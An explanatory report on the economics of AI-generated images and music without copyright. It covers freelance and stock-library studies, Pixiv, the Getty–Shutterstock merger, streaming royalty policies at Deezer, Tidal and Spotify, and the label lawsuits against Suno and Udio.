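People who rely on secrecy don't need the courts unless somebody leaks the information. Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide, but everything a customer types into an AI tool passes through the provider's computers. Anthropic's commercial terms treat the customer's prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information. Midjourney makes images public by default and lets other users remix them. Only customers on its Pro and Mega plans can hide their images with Stealth mode, and even then Midjourney promises only its "best efforts" not to publish them.

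Expert Freelancing's *Midjourney for Freelancers in 2026* calculates that 36 minutes of work at $100 an hour covers a month of Pro, which implies a price of about $60. A designer who now pays $30 would have to pay twice as much to keep the heron hidden, and anyone could see it once the first bag reached a shop.

Secrecy lasts longer when customers can use a product without receiving a copy of it. A software firm can keep its generated code on its own servers and let customers use the program through a browser. ProCD did something similar in the 1990s, when it let America Online subscribers search its listings for about $3 an hour. This does not work for an illustration, because the buyer has to see it and can then take a screenshot.

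The roaster may not need lasting protection if it can earn enough before a rival catches up. Suppose the heron adds $500 a month to the roaster's profit until somebody copies it. If a rival takes two months to notice the bag, print its own and get them into shops, the roaster earns $1,000, which covers the designer's $400 fee. If the heron appears only in online advertisements, a rival can copy it within a week, and the roaster earns about $115. If the picture is for a Christmas blend that sells for two months, a rival that takes two months to copy it does no harm.

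Being first helps the designer in a different way. The designer usually receives the $400 fee before any rival has seen the heron, so copying can't take away that fee, only the chance to license the same picture to a tea company next year.

### Brands and added human work

A trademark is a name, logo or picture that identifies the seller of a product. It needs no human author and can last as long as the firm uses it. If shoppers come to recognize a coffee roaster by its heron logo, the roaster can stop other coffee companies from using a confusingly similar bird. It probably can't stop a greeting-card company from doing so, because few people would think the roaster made the cards. The roaster owns the trademark because it sells goods under it, and the designer who supplied the picture gets no share.

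A generated logo also carries a trademark risk. OpenAI's and Anthropic's indemnities both exclude trademark claims that arise from a customer's use of output in trade. If the heron looks like another company's logo, the roaster has to pay for any dispute.

Adding human work is the only one of these methods that can produce a right against strangers who copy the work itself. Terms.Law's *Midjourney Commercial Use Rights* (2026) advises users to edit images substantially in Photoshop or Illustrator before using them commercially. The Copyright Office's decisions suggest that starting from a drawing also helps. In March 2023 the Office registered *Rose Enigma*, an image the artist Kris Kashtanova generated from a hand drawing. Brinsa explains that the registration covered what survived of the drawing, such as the outline of a mask and the arrangement of rosebuds, but not the lighting and shadows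 that the AI added.

An AI output made from one's own work does not always qualify for copyright. In December 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register *SURYAST*, which an AI system had made by combining the applicant's photograph with van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Office refused because the system had determined how to combine the two pictures. The service adds that courts do not have to follow the Office's view of the law, so they could disagree with its decisions to register or refuse a work.

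Adding human work can also leave a customer worse off under the providers' terms. A designer who uploads a hand-drawn heron to Midjourney gives the company a permanent licence to copy, adapt and sublicense the drawing, and other users may remix it unless Stealth mode is on. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply to output that the customer has modified or combined with products from elsewhere, so a roaster that pays a designer to retouch an OpenAI image may gain a thin copyright but lose the indemnity. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower, covering only claims that arise from the customer's own changes or material.

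### Who can afford these methods

The table compares a coffee chain that has lawyers, shops and a known brand with an illustrator who works alone.

| Method | Coffee chain | Lone illustrator |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity clause | Has its suppliers sign one | Usually signs the client's |
| Secrecy | Can hide a design until launch | Can hide it for about $60 a month, until a client publishes it |
| Own servers | Can keep its app's code there | Of little use for pictures |
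| Trademark | Already has a brand | Can build a name, but clients own their logos |
| Being first | Has shops ready to sell the product | Collects the fee before copying starts |
| Human work | Has to pay for it | Has the skill, but needs the time |

Large firms can also spread fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a lawyer's standard contract and a service that searches for copies together cost $2,000 a year. A firm that uses a thousand pictures pays $2 per picture, while an illustrator who sells twenty pays $100, a quarter of a $400 fee.

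Copyright costs nothing to obtain. An illustrator who draws a heron by hand owns the copyright as soon as the drawing exists, and losing that protection matters more to someone who has few other ways to prevent copying. But enforcing a copyright costs money, and a lawsuit over a $400 picture could easily cost more than it recovered. At least for small commissions, then, losing copyright matters less in practice than the legal difference suggests.

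The evidence that this favours large firms is indirect. OpenAI's output indemnity covers the Enterprise version of ChatGPT but not the plan for smaller teams, and Midjourney offers privacy only on its more expensive plans. But Midjourney also requires large companies to pay more, and Anthropic offers its indemnity to paying API customers of any size. X's and Meta's claims against Bright Data failed despite the companies' size and lawyers. Nobody seems to have measured how much income these methods preserve for large and small sellers.

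Large firms probably have an advantage, but it comes mainly from their brands, shops and servers, which would help them under any copyright law. The gap should be small for an illustrator who lives on commissions, because clients pay for each picture before anyone can copy it. It should be much wider for one who licenses a catalogue of generated pictures, because someone not bound by the licence can offer the same catalogue for free.

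## Images: freelance artists, stock libraries and their buyers

*AI Art in the Gig Economy* (Li, Cheah and Kim, 2025) is the only known attempt to measure how much people who sell AI pictures lose because the pictures lack copyright. It studied freelance platforms, where clients hire people for single jobs, and found that the price of AI art projects fell by about 32 per cent after a US district court ruled against Thaler in August 2023. This figure comes second-hand from one sentence in Yang and Zhang, who do not give the platforms' names, the period or the comparison group, so it is hard to judge how much of the fall the ruling caused.

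### What a 32 per cent fall would mean

A 32 per cent fall would cut the price of the coffee roaster's AI-generated heron picture from $400 to $272. The designer would lose $128, and the roaster would save that amount but get a picture that its rivals can copy. The roaster would be $72 worse off overall if the exclusive right was worth $200 to it, and $78 better off if the right was worth only $50.

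A price fall this large is odd because freelance platforms are crowded, and sellers who charge little more than their costs can't cut prices by a third. Perhaps sellers of AI art were charging well above their costs in the summer of 2023, when many clients had never used an image model. The mix of jobs may also have changed. Suppose clients order 100 pieces of AI art a month, 50 advertising pictures at $150 and 50 pet portraits at $50, for an average price of $100. After the ruling, the clients for 39 of the advertising pictures hire human illustrators instead because they want pictures they can own. The average price of the remaining 61 jobs is $68, although no freelancer has cut a price. In that case the ruling would have moved work to human artists, and the sellers of pet portraits would have lost nothing.

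The August ruling made many more clients aware of a rule that the Copyright Office had already applied to Thaler's picture and to *Zarya of the Dawn*. Clients who already knew the rule were presumably paying less before the ruling, so the 32 per cent would understate the full cost of having no copyright. But some clients may have wrongly concluded that nobody could own any picture made with AI. Yavuz (2023) pointed out two weeks later, in *What the latest US court ruling means for AI-generated art's copyright status*, that the judge objected to the lack of a "guiding human hand" and that other AI-assisted art might still qualify. Clients who overreacted in this way would push the estimate up.

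AI was also getting better and cheaper. OpenAI added its DALL·E 3 image generator to ChatGPT in October 2023, two months after the ruling, and clients who had been paying freelancers for AI pictures could then make them themselves. Comparing AI art with handmade art would remove the effect of a general slump in demand, but not the effect of better AI, which hurts freelancers who sell AI images more than those who work by hand.

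Demand for freelance image work was already falling before the ruling. Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) covers a study of more than 1.3 million job posts on a large freelance platform. Posts for image-making jobs fell by 17 per cent compared with posts for manual work, and posts for writing, coding and engineering jobs fell by 21 per cent. The data end in July 2023, a month before the judge ruled, so those clients were reacting to the tools or to news about them.

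So the 32 per cent is best taken as a rough sign that clients of AI artists care about ownership. It is the only market estimate available for φ, the strength of protection in Yang and Zhang's model, and it could be much too high or much too low.

### Freelancers who compete with a prompt

*The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure* (Hwang and Yang, 2025) found that creative freelancers who mentioned AI tools in their profiles or descriptions earned less per project and per hour than those who didn't, as we would expect if clients pay less for pictures they cannot own. The study used 2024 data on 957 creators on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and 6,192 on Behance, a portfolio site for creative professionals. Creators who mentioned AI also had fewer followers, but the difference in project prices remained among creators with similar numbers of followers. Outside creative work, freelancers who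 advertised AI skills charged more than those who didn't.

That pattern fits the copyright explanation, because someone who hires a data analyst seldom needs to stop others from copying the result. It fits just as well if clients believe that AI art takes little effort, or if weaker artists were quicker to take up AI. One finding counts against copyright as the main cause. Among the 1.54 per cent of creators who sold both AI-assisted work and work they described as free of AI, Hwang and Yang found no significant difference between the prices of the two. If ownership mattered much to clients, these artists should have had to charge less for the AI-assisted work. The group is small, though, and its members may edit their AI pictures enough to earn a copyright in the edits.

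AI can also lower the price of work that a freelancer does by hand, because a client can cite AI as an alternative without using it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh who sell to clients abroad through online platforms. A student who used to do graphic design said freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but that designers now charge $1, $2 or $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. When another freelancer asked a client why the offer was so low, the client answered, "I can do this with AI, too."

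A drop from $5 to between $1 and $3 is 40 to 80 per cent, larger than the one Li, Cheah and Kim attribute to the ruling, and no court ruling caused it. The client's threat works under any copyright law, as long as the client would accept a generated logo. In principle the freelancer could reply that only a person can sell the client a copyright. But nobody is going to sue over the copyright in a $2 drawing, and a shop protects its logo mainly through trademark.

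Some clients who threaten to use AI can't finish the job with it. One designer in the interviews said many clients now generate an idea with AI and send it to her as the brief, and she has to redo it. The client has done part of the work she used to charge for.

Gallup offers some evidence against a general collapse in artists' work. In US Census Bureau data, which include freelancers, artists' total hours rose from 2022 and remained high through 2024. About one artist in four told Gallup that they used AI frequently, compared with one worker in five across the economy, and artists used it more than others for generating ideas. But longer hours don't necessarily mean higher income. The Bangladeshi designer who charges $2 for a logo must now sell five to earn what two used to bring in, and data on hours would show the extra work but not the lower price.

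### One image model on two art platforms

In October 2022, the same image model reached two large communities of anime artists, one in China and one in Japan. Researchers came to very different conclusions about how the artists fared.

On 3 October, the US service NovelAI, which charged $10 to $25 a month, launched an image generator it had trained on anime pictures. Three days later, hackers published the model and its training code, and anyone with a suitable computer could then run it for almost nothing. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) used the leak as a natural experiment. China had no image generator of its own at the time, and foreign ones were hard to reach, so the leak suddenly gave Chinese artists access to the technology.

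Zhang and his co-authors collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 on a platform where customers post a description and a budget and artists take the job. They used a method called difference-in-differences to compare orders for paintings of anime characters, which the model could make, with orders for wallpaper, which it could not. For example, if anime orders rose from 100 to 250 a week while wallpaper orders rose from 100 to 110, they would attribute ten of the extra anime orders to general growth and the other 140 to the leak.

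They report that the average price fell by 64 per cent, the number of orders rose by 121 per cent and total revenue rose by 56 per cent. These percentages are inconsistent, because 121 per cent more orders at a 64 per cent lower price would reduce revenue by about 20 per cent. The figures fit almost exactly if they are changes in logarithms, which economists often use in such estimates, because −0.64 and 1.21 add up to 0.57, close to the reported 0.56. In ordinary percentages, the price would then have fallen by about 47 per cent, orders would have more than tripled and revenue would have risen by about 75 per cent. Either way, artists as a group took in more money by selling many more pictures at a lower price.

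Almost all the growth came from personal orders, while the price, number and revenue of commercial orders stayed fairly stable. One possible explanation is that businesses wanted pictures they could own and private customers did not care. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the model could replace only simple work because it often got details wrong. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The data end before the US ruling and before the Beijing Internet Court held in late 2023 that a user owned the copyright in a picture he had made with text prompts, so customers on the platform had little reason to think about ownership.

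Artists who had registered before the leak won 97 per cent of the orders after it. Newcomers with a free model did not take over the market in those four months, though that is a short time to build a reputation. Established artists already had reviews and customers, which are complementary assets in Teece's sense. They could also use the leaked model without paying NovelAI. The whole gain therefore went to customers, artists and perhaps the platform, much as in the earlier example with a free tool.

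In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese site with more than 100 million registered users, where artists post anime and manga pictures. Viewing is free, but artists with a following can sell fans monthly subscriptions to extra work or take paid requests, so their income depends mostly on how many people notice their pictures. Pixiv takes 10 per cent of subscription and request payments, and also sells advertising and a 550-yen monthly premium membership.

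In November 2022 about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv came from AI, but only 4 per cent of new comics, because the model could not keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Kim, Jin and Lee therefore used comic artists as the comparison group. They left out artists who used AI, less than 0.5 per cent of established artists. After the model's launch, illustrators posted 10.1 per cent fewer pictures than they would have if they had followed the comic artists' trend. The fall was 14.3 per cent among illustrators who linked to a site where they sold their work. AI had some effect on comics too, so the true fall may be a little larger.

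Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less often. Artists who drew characters that AI users favoured, such as those from a popular game, lost more bookmarks and posted less than others. The most exposed 15 per cent of illustrators tried to get away from AI by avoiding the tags its users favoured and drawing characters from more series. Kim and colleagues have no data on artists' income, but fans are unlikely to subscribe to an artist whose pictures they never see.

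The two results are compatible because the platforms sell different things. A customer in China orders a particular picture, such as a portrait of her own character. When the price falls, more people place orders, and artists who use the model can fill them. Pixiv viewers order nothing and scroll past whatever appears, so each AI picture takes a place that a human artist's work might have had. The Chinese study also included artists who used AI, whereas Kim and her co-authors measured only those who did not.

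Copyright plays little part in either case. The portrait is of no use to anyone except the customer. On Pixiv, many illustrators draw characters that belong to companies such as Nintendo, and they make their money from their fans rather than from the right to stop copying. Copyright for AI pictures would probably not help these artists and might attract more AI users to compete with them.

Much of this evidence is now four years old. Newer image models keep a character consistent from one picture to the next far better than NovelAI's did in 2022, so comic artists are probably less protected from AI competition than they were then.

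### How a stock library earns money

The stock image market was worth about $6.4 billion in 2022. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) describes how one of the largest stock libraries works. Its buyers are mostly businesses, bloggers and journalists, who pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures and may use them for as long as they subscribe. The library sets one price for all pictures, so a photograph that took a day to make earns the same per licence as a quick snapshot. The photographer or illustrator receives 33 per cent of the net price. If a licence brings in $3, the artist gets 99 cents and the library keeps $2.01 to pay for the website, the search engine and the staff who check every submission.

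The large stock libraries, Adobe, Getty Images and Shutterstock, also sell their own image generators. Each has set up some form of payment for contributors whose pictures helped to train its generator. They indemnify business customers against infringement claims over the generated images.

A library's own generator can compete with its catalogue. Suppose a generated picture sells for $1, costs the library 10 cents in computing and adds 10 cents to the contributors' training payments. The library keeps 80 cents, against $2.01 from a licence, so it earns $1.21 less when a customer switches to the generator. It gains only if the customer would otherwise have gone to Midjourney or ChatGPT, but because customers can do that, it has to offer a generator anyway. Contributors lose a larger share of their earnings than the library does, since they split 10 cents from the generated picture, while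 one of them would have received 99 cents from the licence.

Stock library customers lose less from the lack of copyright in AI-made pictures than clients who commission a picture. A coffee roaster that licenses a stock picture of a heron never had exclusive use of it, since any other coffee company with a subscription could download the same one. The library has more to lose. A customer who keeps using a photograph after cancelling the subscription infringes copyright, but a customer who does the same with a purely AI-made picture only breaks the contract. A stranger who copies the AI-made picture from the customer's website neither infringes copyright nor breaks a contract.

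### A library that admitted AI pictures

In December 2022 the library that Goldberg and Lam studied began accepting AI pictures if sellers labelled them. It still banned AI pictures that showed brand names, because of legal worries, and those meant mainly for editorial use, such as news. Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a separate market and compared the markets open to AI with those that stayed closed. The sample held over 3.2 million pictures from 62,000 sellers, most of them individuals or firms of two or three people (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*).

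| Measure, per month | Change in markets open to AI |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | Up 88 per cent, or about 940 |
| Active sellers who do not use AI | Down 23 per cent, or about 230 |
| New pictures | Up 78 per cent, or about 4,900 |
| New pictures made without AI | Down by about 800 |
| Pictures sold | Up 39 per cent |
| Variety of pictures | Up 28 to 35 per cent |
| Quality of new pictures | Up about 2 per cent |

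Quality here means how well a picture would sell, as predicted by a statistical model. It also improved among pictures made without AI, and Goldberg and Lam think this is because the weaker artists left. The table supports their explanation. The number of human sellers fell by almost a quarter, but human-made pictures fell by only about an eighth, which suggests that the people who left had been uploading less than average.

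The number of new pictures rose by 78 per cent but sales rose by only 39 per cent, so each picture sold roughly 22 per cent less often. Sales per active seller fell by about a quarter, and sellers could not raise their prices to compensate because the library charges the same price for everything. These calculations are rough, since old pictures keep selling after their makers stop uploading.

A drop of that size matters much more to a photographer than to someone with an image model. Suppose a photographer spends $200 on a shoot that yields 50 pictures, and each sells five licences at 99 cents. The photographer earns about $248, a profit of $48. If sales fall by 22 per cent, the photographer earns $193 and loses $7. A seller who pays $30 for an image model and sells the same reduced number of licences still makes a profit of $163. Copyright does not affect this comparison, because both sellers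 receive 99 cents a licence whether or not the law protects the picture.

Human sellers lost less ground to AI in pictures of people than in pictures of landscapes, food or objects. The library requires a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this is harder to supply for an AI-generated face. This legal explanation is uncertain, because the image models of the time also drew people badly, often with too many fingers. In small markets for unusual subjects, AI took over production almost completely. Buyers there gained the most, because they had previously had little to choose from. In the largest markets, the quality of the pictures buyers chose improved much less, possibly because good ones became harder to find.

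Goldberg and Lam's comparison probably overstates the human losses. A photographer who can no longer sell pictures of lakes may start to photograph branded trainers, which AI sellers are not allowed to offer. Such moves lower the number of human pictures in the open markets and raise it in the closed ones. Goldberg and Lam count the gap between the two as the effect of AI, although some of the photographers have only moved.

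The library itself seems to have done well. Goldberg and Lam conclude that it attracted new buyers as well as new sellers. But its revenue may have grown by less than 39 per cent, because a subscriber pays the same whether they download six or nine of the ten pictures in their monthly allowance.

In the earlier croissant example, a stock library closed because anyone could republish its catalogue. The library studied here stayed open and sold more, even though copiers can tell from its labels which pictures have the weakest protection. Buyers evidently pay for search, choice and a clear licence as well as for the picture. But when the library began accepting AI pictures, the rest of its catalogue still had copyright. In the small markets that AI has taken over, a competitor could offer nearly the same selection without infringing copyright, if it obtained the pictures without agreeing to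 the library's terms.

### Who gained

The table shows who gained in each study. Only Li, Cheah and Kim studied a change in what people knew about the law.

| Study | Buyers | Platform | Sellers who use AI | Artists who don't | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Cheah and Kim | Paid less for weaker rights | Not known | Lost about a third of the price | Not known | A court ruling |
| Zhang and colleagues | Paid less and ordered more | Handled more revenue | Earned more as a group, together with artists who don't | Not counted separately | A free image model |
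| Kim and colleagues | Had more pictures to look at | Could gain if AI brings in visitors | Gained viewers | Lost viewers and posted less | A cheap image model |
| Goldberg and Lam | Got more variety and slightly better pictures | Sold more | Entered in large numbers | Lost sales, and almost a quarter left | A new rule on what the library accepts |

Buyers did well in all of these cases, though this is less certain for those who wanted exclusive rights. Human artists did worst where their pictures competed directly with AI pictures for attention or for a place in search results, and better where a customer chose the artist for a particular job. None of the researchers measured what the owners of the image models earned. NovelAI earned nothing from the leaked copies of its model, and sellers on the stock library paid for their image tools whether or not their pictures sold.

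China could provide a better test of the legal rule. The Beijing Internet Court protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion, giving weight to how the user had written and adjusted his prompts. Yang and Zhang note that in 2025 a court in Changshu also protected an AI picture and ordered the people who had copied it to pay 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. If clients pay for ownership, the price of AI art should have risen on Chinese platforms after the Beijing decision and fallen on American ones after the Thaler ruling. Both markets had access to improving image models in those years, so a gap between them would be hard to attribute to the models alone.

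### Getty and Shutterstock

In January 2025 Getty Images and Shutterstock, two of the largest stock libraries, agreed to a merger worth about $3.7 billion. Getty called it off at the start of July 2026. The US Department of Justice had cleared the merger without conditions, according to Begeek's *Getty Images lâche Shutterstock* (2026), which links the deal's failure to pressure on the industry from generative AI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority would allow it only if the companies sold Shutterstock's editorial business, which supplies news, sport and celebrity pictures. Law360's *Getty Abandons Shutterstock Buy Amid Spinoff Mandate* adds that the companies had earlier offered to sell that business, and that the regulator saw Getty's later refusal to do so as a change of course.

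The condition concerned competition in news pictures. The cost of generating an ordinary stock picture, such as the cafés' croissant, limits what a library can charge, even if few libraries are left. Nobody can generate a photograph of last night's cup final, so a newspaper must buy one from somebody who was there, and it may have to pay more if fewer agencies are in the stadium. Editorial pictures also have a human author, so the agency can stop other newspapers from copying them.

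Getty may have refused to sell Shutterstock's editorial business because AI threatened it less than the rest of the company. It may also have decided that the rest was no longer worth the price agreed 18 months earlier, or have tired of waiting. The merger would have given Getty more control over pictures that are scarce because a photographer had to be there to take them, but it could not have made generic pictures, such as those of croissants, scarce again.

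## Music: streaming royalties, generators and record labels

Like a stock library, a music streaming service sells access to a whole catalogue for a monthly fee, but it pays its suppliers differently, under what the industry calls the pro-rata model. It sets aside a share of its revenue and divides that pool among tracks in proportion to their plays. The pool does not grow when people listen more, so each play of an AI track makes everyone else's plays worth slightly less.

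A track contains two works, the song (its melody and words) and the recording (one performance of that song). When someone streams Whitney Houston's "I Will Always Love You", her label earns from the recording and Dolly Parton, who wrote it, earns from the song. Streaming services pay recording royalties to a label or to a distributor, which delivers independent artists' tracks to the services. Part of the song royalties goes through collecting societies, which license songs for songwriters and publishers, such as ASCAP and BMI in the United States and GEMA in Germany.

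### What 1 per cent of plays is worth

Suppose a service takes in $1 million in a month. It keeps $300,000 and pays out $550,000 for recordings and $150,000 for songs, which is close to the usual split. Listeners play 200 million tracks, so each play earns 0.275 cents for the recording and 0.075 cents for the song. AI tracks get 2 million plays, or 1 per cent. Nobody claims song royalties for them, so the songwriters of the other tracks share the whole song pool.

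| | Service pays for AI plays | Service leaves AI plays out of the count | Service refuses to pay and keeps the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who upload AI tracks | $5,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Labels and artists | $544,500 | $550,000 | $544,500 |
| Songwriters and publishers | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Service | $300,000 | $300,000 | $305,500 |

If the service pays for AI plays, the $5,500 comes entirely from labels and artists. They get it back only if the service stops paying for those plays and also drops them from the play count. Tidal, a smaller streaming service, made wholly AI-generated recordings ineligible for royalties in its *AI Policy*, but did not specify who would receive the money instead.

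The service earns nothing extra from AI music that other people upload, unless that music attracts subscribers. The service could earn more by supplying AI tracks itself and collecting the $5,500.

An individual artist loses very little when a streaming service pays for AI plays. A band with 100,000 plays a month earns $275 from its recordings, compared with about $278 if the service leaves AI plays out. The sums are larger across Spotify, the biggest service. Its annual payouts grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare* (2026), and 1 per cent of the 2024 figure is $100 million.

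Much of the money for AI tracks would go to fraudsters. Someone can upload thousands of generated tracks and have software play each a few times, which is harder to notice than a million plays of one song. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French service Deezer found up to 85 per cent of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer pays no royalties on fake plays. If 85 per cent of the AI plays in the example were fake and the service caught them all, AI uploaders would collect about $830 instead of $5,500. Catching fake plays would therefore protect human artists almost as well as refusing to pay for any AI music.

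### How much AI music people upload and hear

Deezer has published the longest series of figures. The table combines numbers from Creative Industries News' *Deezer-commissioned survey shows consumers want AI music tagged*, The Fader, and PCWPlus' Hungarian report *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks uploaded to Deezer per day | Share of all uploads |
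|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| Spring 2026 | About 75,000 | About 44% |
| June 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over half on the busiest days |

Deezer was still receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day in October 2026. These tracks get only 1 to 3 per cent of plays on Deezer, but that share understates how much people would listen to them elsewhere, because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations and playlists. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if people see AI uploads as a serious problem.

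Tidal has similar figures. Houghton (2026) reports in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* that 43 per cent of the tracks Tidal received over 90 days to late November 2026 were wholly AI-generated, and that the share passed 60 per cent on 6 November. Tidal had labelled about 27 million tracks as AI-generated, or 6.3 per cent of its catalogue. About 94 per cent of these came from Suno, which generates complete songs, including the singing, from a written prompt. Only about a million of the labelled tracks, or 4 per cent, had been played in the previous three months. But Tidal had stopped paying for AI tracks in July, so fraudsters no longer had a reason to run up fake plays there.

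AI music reaches many people in small amounts. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). Among the streaming users surveyed, 74 per cent thought they had none. One such track among 500 songs puts someone in the 57 per cent, so the figure is compatible with these tracks making up 1 to 3 per cent of plays.

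A few AI acts find an audience. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper, describes the Velvet Sundown, a band with more than 850,000 monthly Spotify listeners whose self-described creator revealed that it was wholly AI-generated. If each listener played three of its tracks a month, the recordings would earn about $7,000 a month at the example's rates.

### What a missing copyright changes

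A streaming service can pay for a recording that nobody owns, because its contract with the distributor bases payment on plays. But the maker can't stop other people from using the track. Suppose an AI-generated lullaby gets a million plays a month and earns $2,750. If a stranger uploads a copy under another title and takes a third of the plays, the maker loses about $900 a month. Spotify's spam filter looks for duplicates, and the maker could ask Spotify to remove the copy, but Spotify would decide which version to keep.

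The lullaby also earns less on YouTube. YouTube's Content ID system finds videos that use a registered recording and lets the owner collect the advertising money. It accepts only material to which the claimant has exclusive rights, which the maker lacks, so the maker gets nothing when parents put the lullaby in their home videos. McNeal (2026) notes in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* that YouTube Music has also begun to label AI music. YouTube's rules exclude mass-produced, repetitive videos from advertising revenue sharing, whether or not AI made them.

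Song royalties depend on copyright more directly. ASCAP, BMI and the Canadian society SOCAN announced in October 2025 that they would register partly AI-generated songs but not wholly AI-generated ones. GEMA also requires a human author. The societies collect royalties for the performance of a song. The remaining song royalties are for reproducing it, and services likewise owe these only for songs under copyright. A wholly AI-generated track in the example therefore earns 0.275 cents a play instead of 0.35, or 21 per cent less.

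The law treats the song and the recording separately, so a track can have copyright in one and not the other.

| How someone made the track | Copyright in the recording | Copyright in the song | Can register with ASCAP or BMI | Tidal from 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote and performed it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keeps it |
| A person wrote the words, and AI did the music and singing | No | Words only | Yes, as partly AI | Probably deletes it |
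| AI wrote the song, and a person performed it | Yes | No | No | Keeps it |
| A person only typed a prompt | No | No | No | Deletes it |

Businesses that play music in public can gain when AI-generated songs have no copyright. A café normally needs licences from the collecting societies, but it owes them nothing for wholly AI-generated songs. If its licences cost $400 a year, playing only those songs would save the café $400, and songwriters would lose that money. If AI-generated songs had copyright, their makers could charge the café, though competition among them would keep the price low.

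### How the services treat AI tracks

No law requires a streaming service to carry a track, so the services set their own rules.

| Service | Keeps wholly AI-generated tracks | Recommends them | Pays for genuine plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Yes, except spam and impersonation | Not if the artist is an "AI Persona", by default | Yes |
| Deezer | Yes, unless they have fake plays or nobody has played them for six months | No | Yes |
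| SoundCloud | Yes | No special rule reported | Yes |
| Tidal | No, from 9 December 2026 | No | Not since July 2026 |
| Bandcamp | No, and it also bans mostly AI-made music | No | No |

Spotify began marking some artist profiles as AI Personas in September 2026. The badge means the artist's public identity doesn't represent a real person, regardless of how the music was made. A human singer who uses AI can still qualify as a verified artist and can list the AI's contribution in the credits.

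Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, reports that Spotify had removed more than 50 million tracks from its recommendations by October and that it pays standard royalties on legitimate plays of AI music. He also reports that Spotify deleted over 75 million tracks in the past year. That figure covers all spam, including human-made spam, and may be old, because Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reported the same one in September 2025.

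Tidal's ban is stricter but applies only to wholly AI-generated recordings. Tidal concedes in its policy that a track that is 99 per cent AI may go unlabelled, so uploaders have a reason to add a little human singing. Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*, points out that Tidal loses little from the ban because hardly anyone plays the tracks. The ban could also catch some human artists. The supplier of Tidal's detection software gives 0.02 per cent as the upper limit for its false-positive rate, so if Tidal receives 100,000 human-made tracks a day, the software could wrongly flag up to 20 of them.

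Spotify pays for AI recordings although they have no copyright, and Tidal could delete them even if they had it. Their streaming income therefore depends mostly on each service's policy.

### Suno, Udio and the record labels

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and its rival Udio for training their models on copyrighted recordings without permission. Some of the cases have since ended in partnerships.

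| | Universal | Warner | Sony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udio | Settled, October 2025 | Settled, November 2025 | Still in court |
| Suno | Still in court | Settled, November 2025 | Still in court |

Universal and Udio agreed to build a licensed service in which users' songs would stay inside a "walled garden". Udio switched off downloads immediately, then gave users 48 hours to save their existing songs after they protested. Warner allowed Suno to keep downloads, but only for paying users, who had a monthly limit and could pay for more. Users on free accounts could only play and share their songs. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno had begun training on licensed music under the Warner deal by September 2026.

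In 2025 Suno's terms gave paying subscribers its rights in their songs and allowed them to sell the songs, while free users could make only non-commercial use of theirs. Like OpenAI's assignment of output, the transfer of rights amounted to a promise not to object, in this case to subscribers uploading their songs to Spotify.

The remaining lawsuits have grown. Universal and Sony filed a second case against Suno on 18 September 2026 over 60,202 recordings, after the judge said the extra works belonged in a parallel case (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). The labels argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its newest models, v6, on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). In New York, Sony filed a second suit against an AI music company after a court refused to let it expand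 its original one (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

The number of recordings matters because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. The original case against Suno covers 560 recordings, for a maximum of $84 million, and the second case raises that maximum by about $9 billion. Even at the usual minimum of $750 a work, Suno would owe about $45 million if it lost. A large award is far from certain, but the risk gives Suno a strong reason to settle.

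Suno argues that its training was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. In its answer to the second suit, it also admitted downloading training audio from YouTube with the program YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October Suno asked the court to pause that suit until the judge in the original case rules on fair use.

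Two other rulings have strengthened the labels' position. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reported on 1 August that GEMA had won its case against Suno in Europe. In September a US appeals court rejected a fair-use defence by an AI company that had copied material from the publisher Thomson Reuters (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). But that company wasn't making music, and the ruling does not bind the Massachusetts court hearing the Suno cases.

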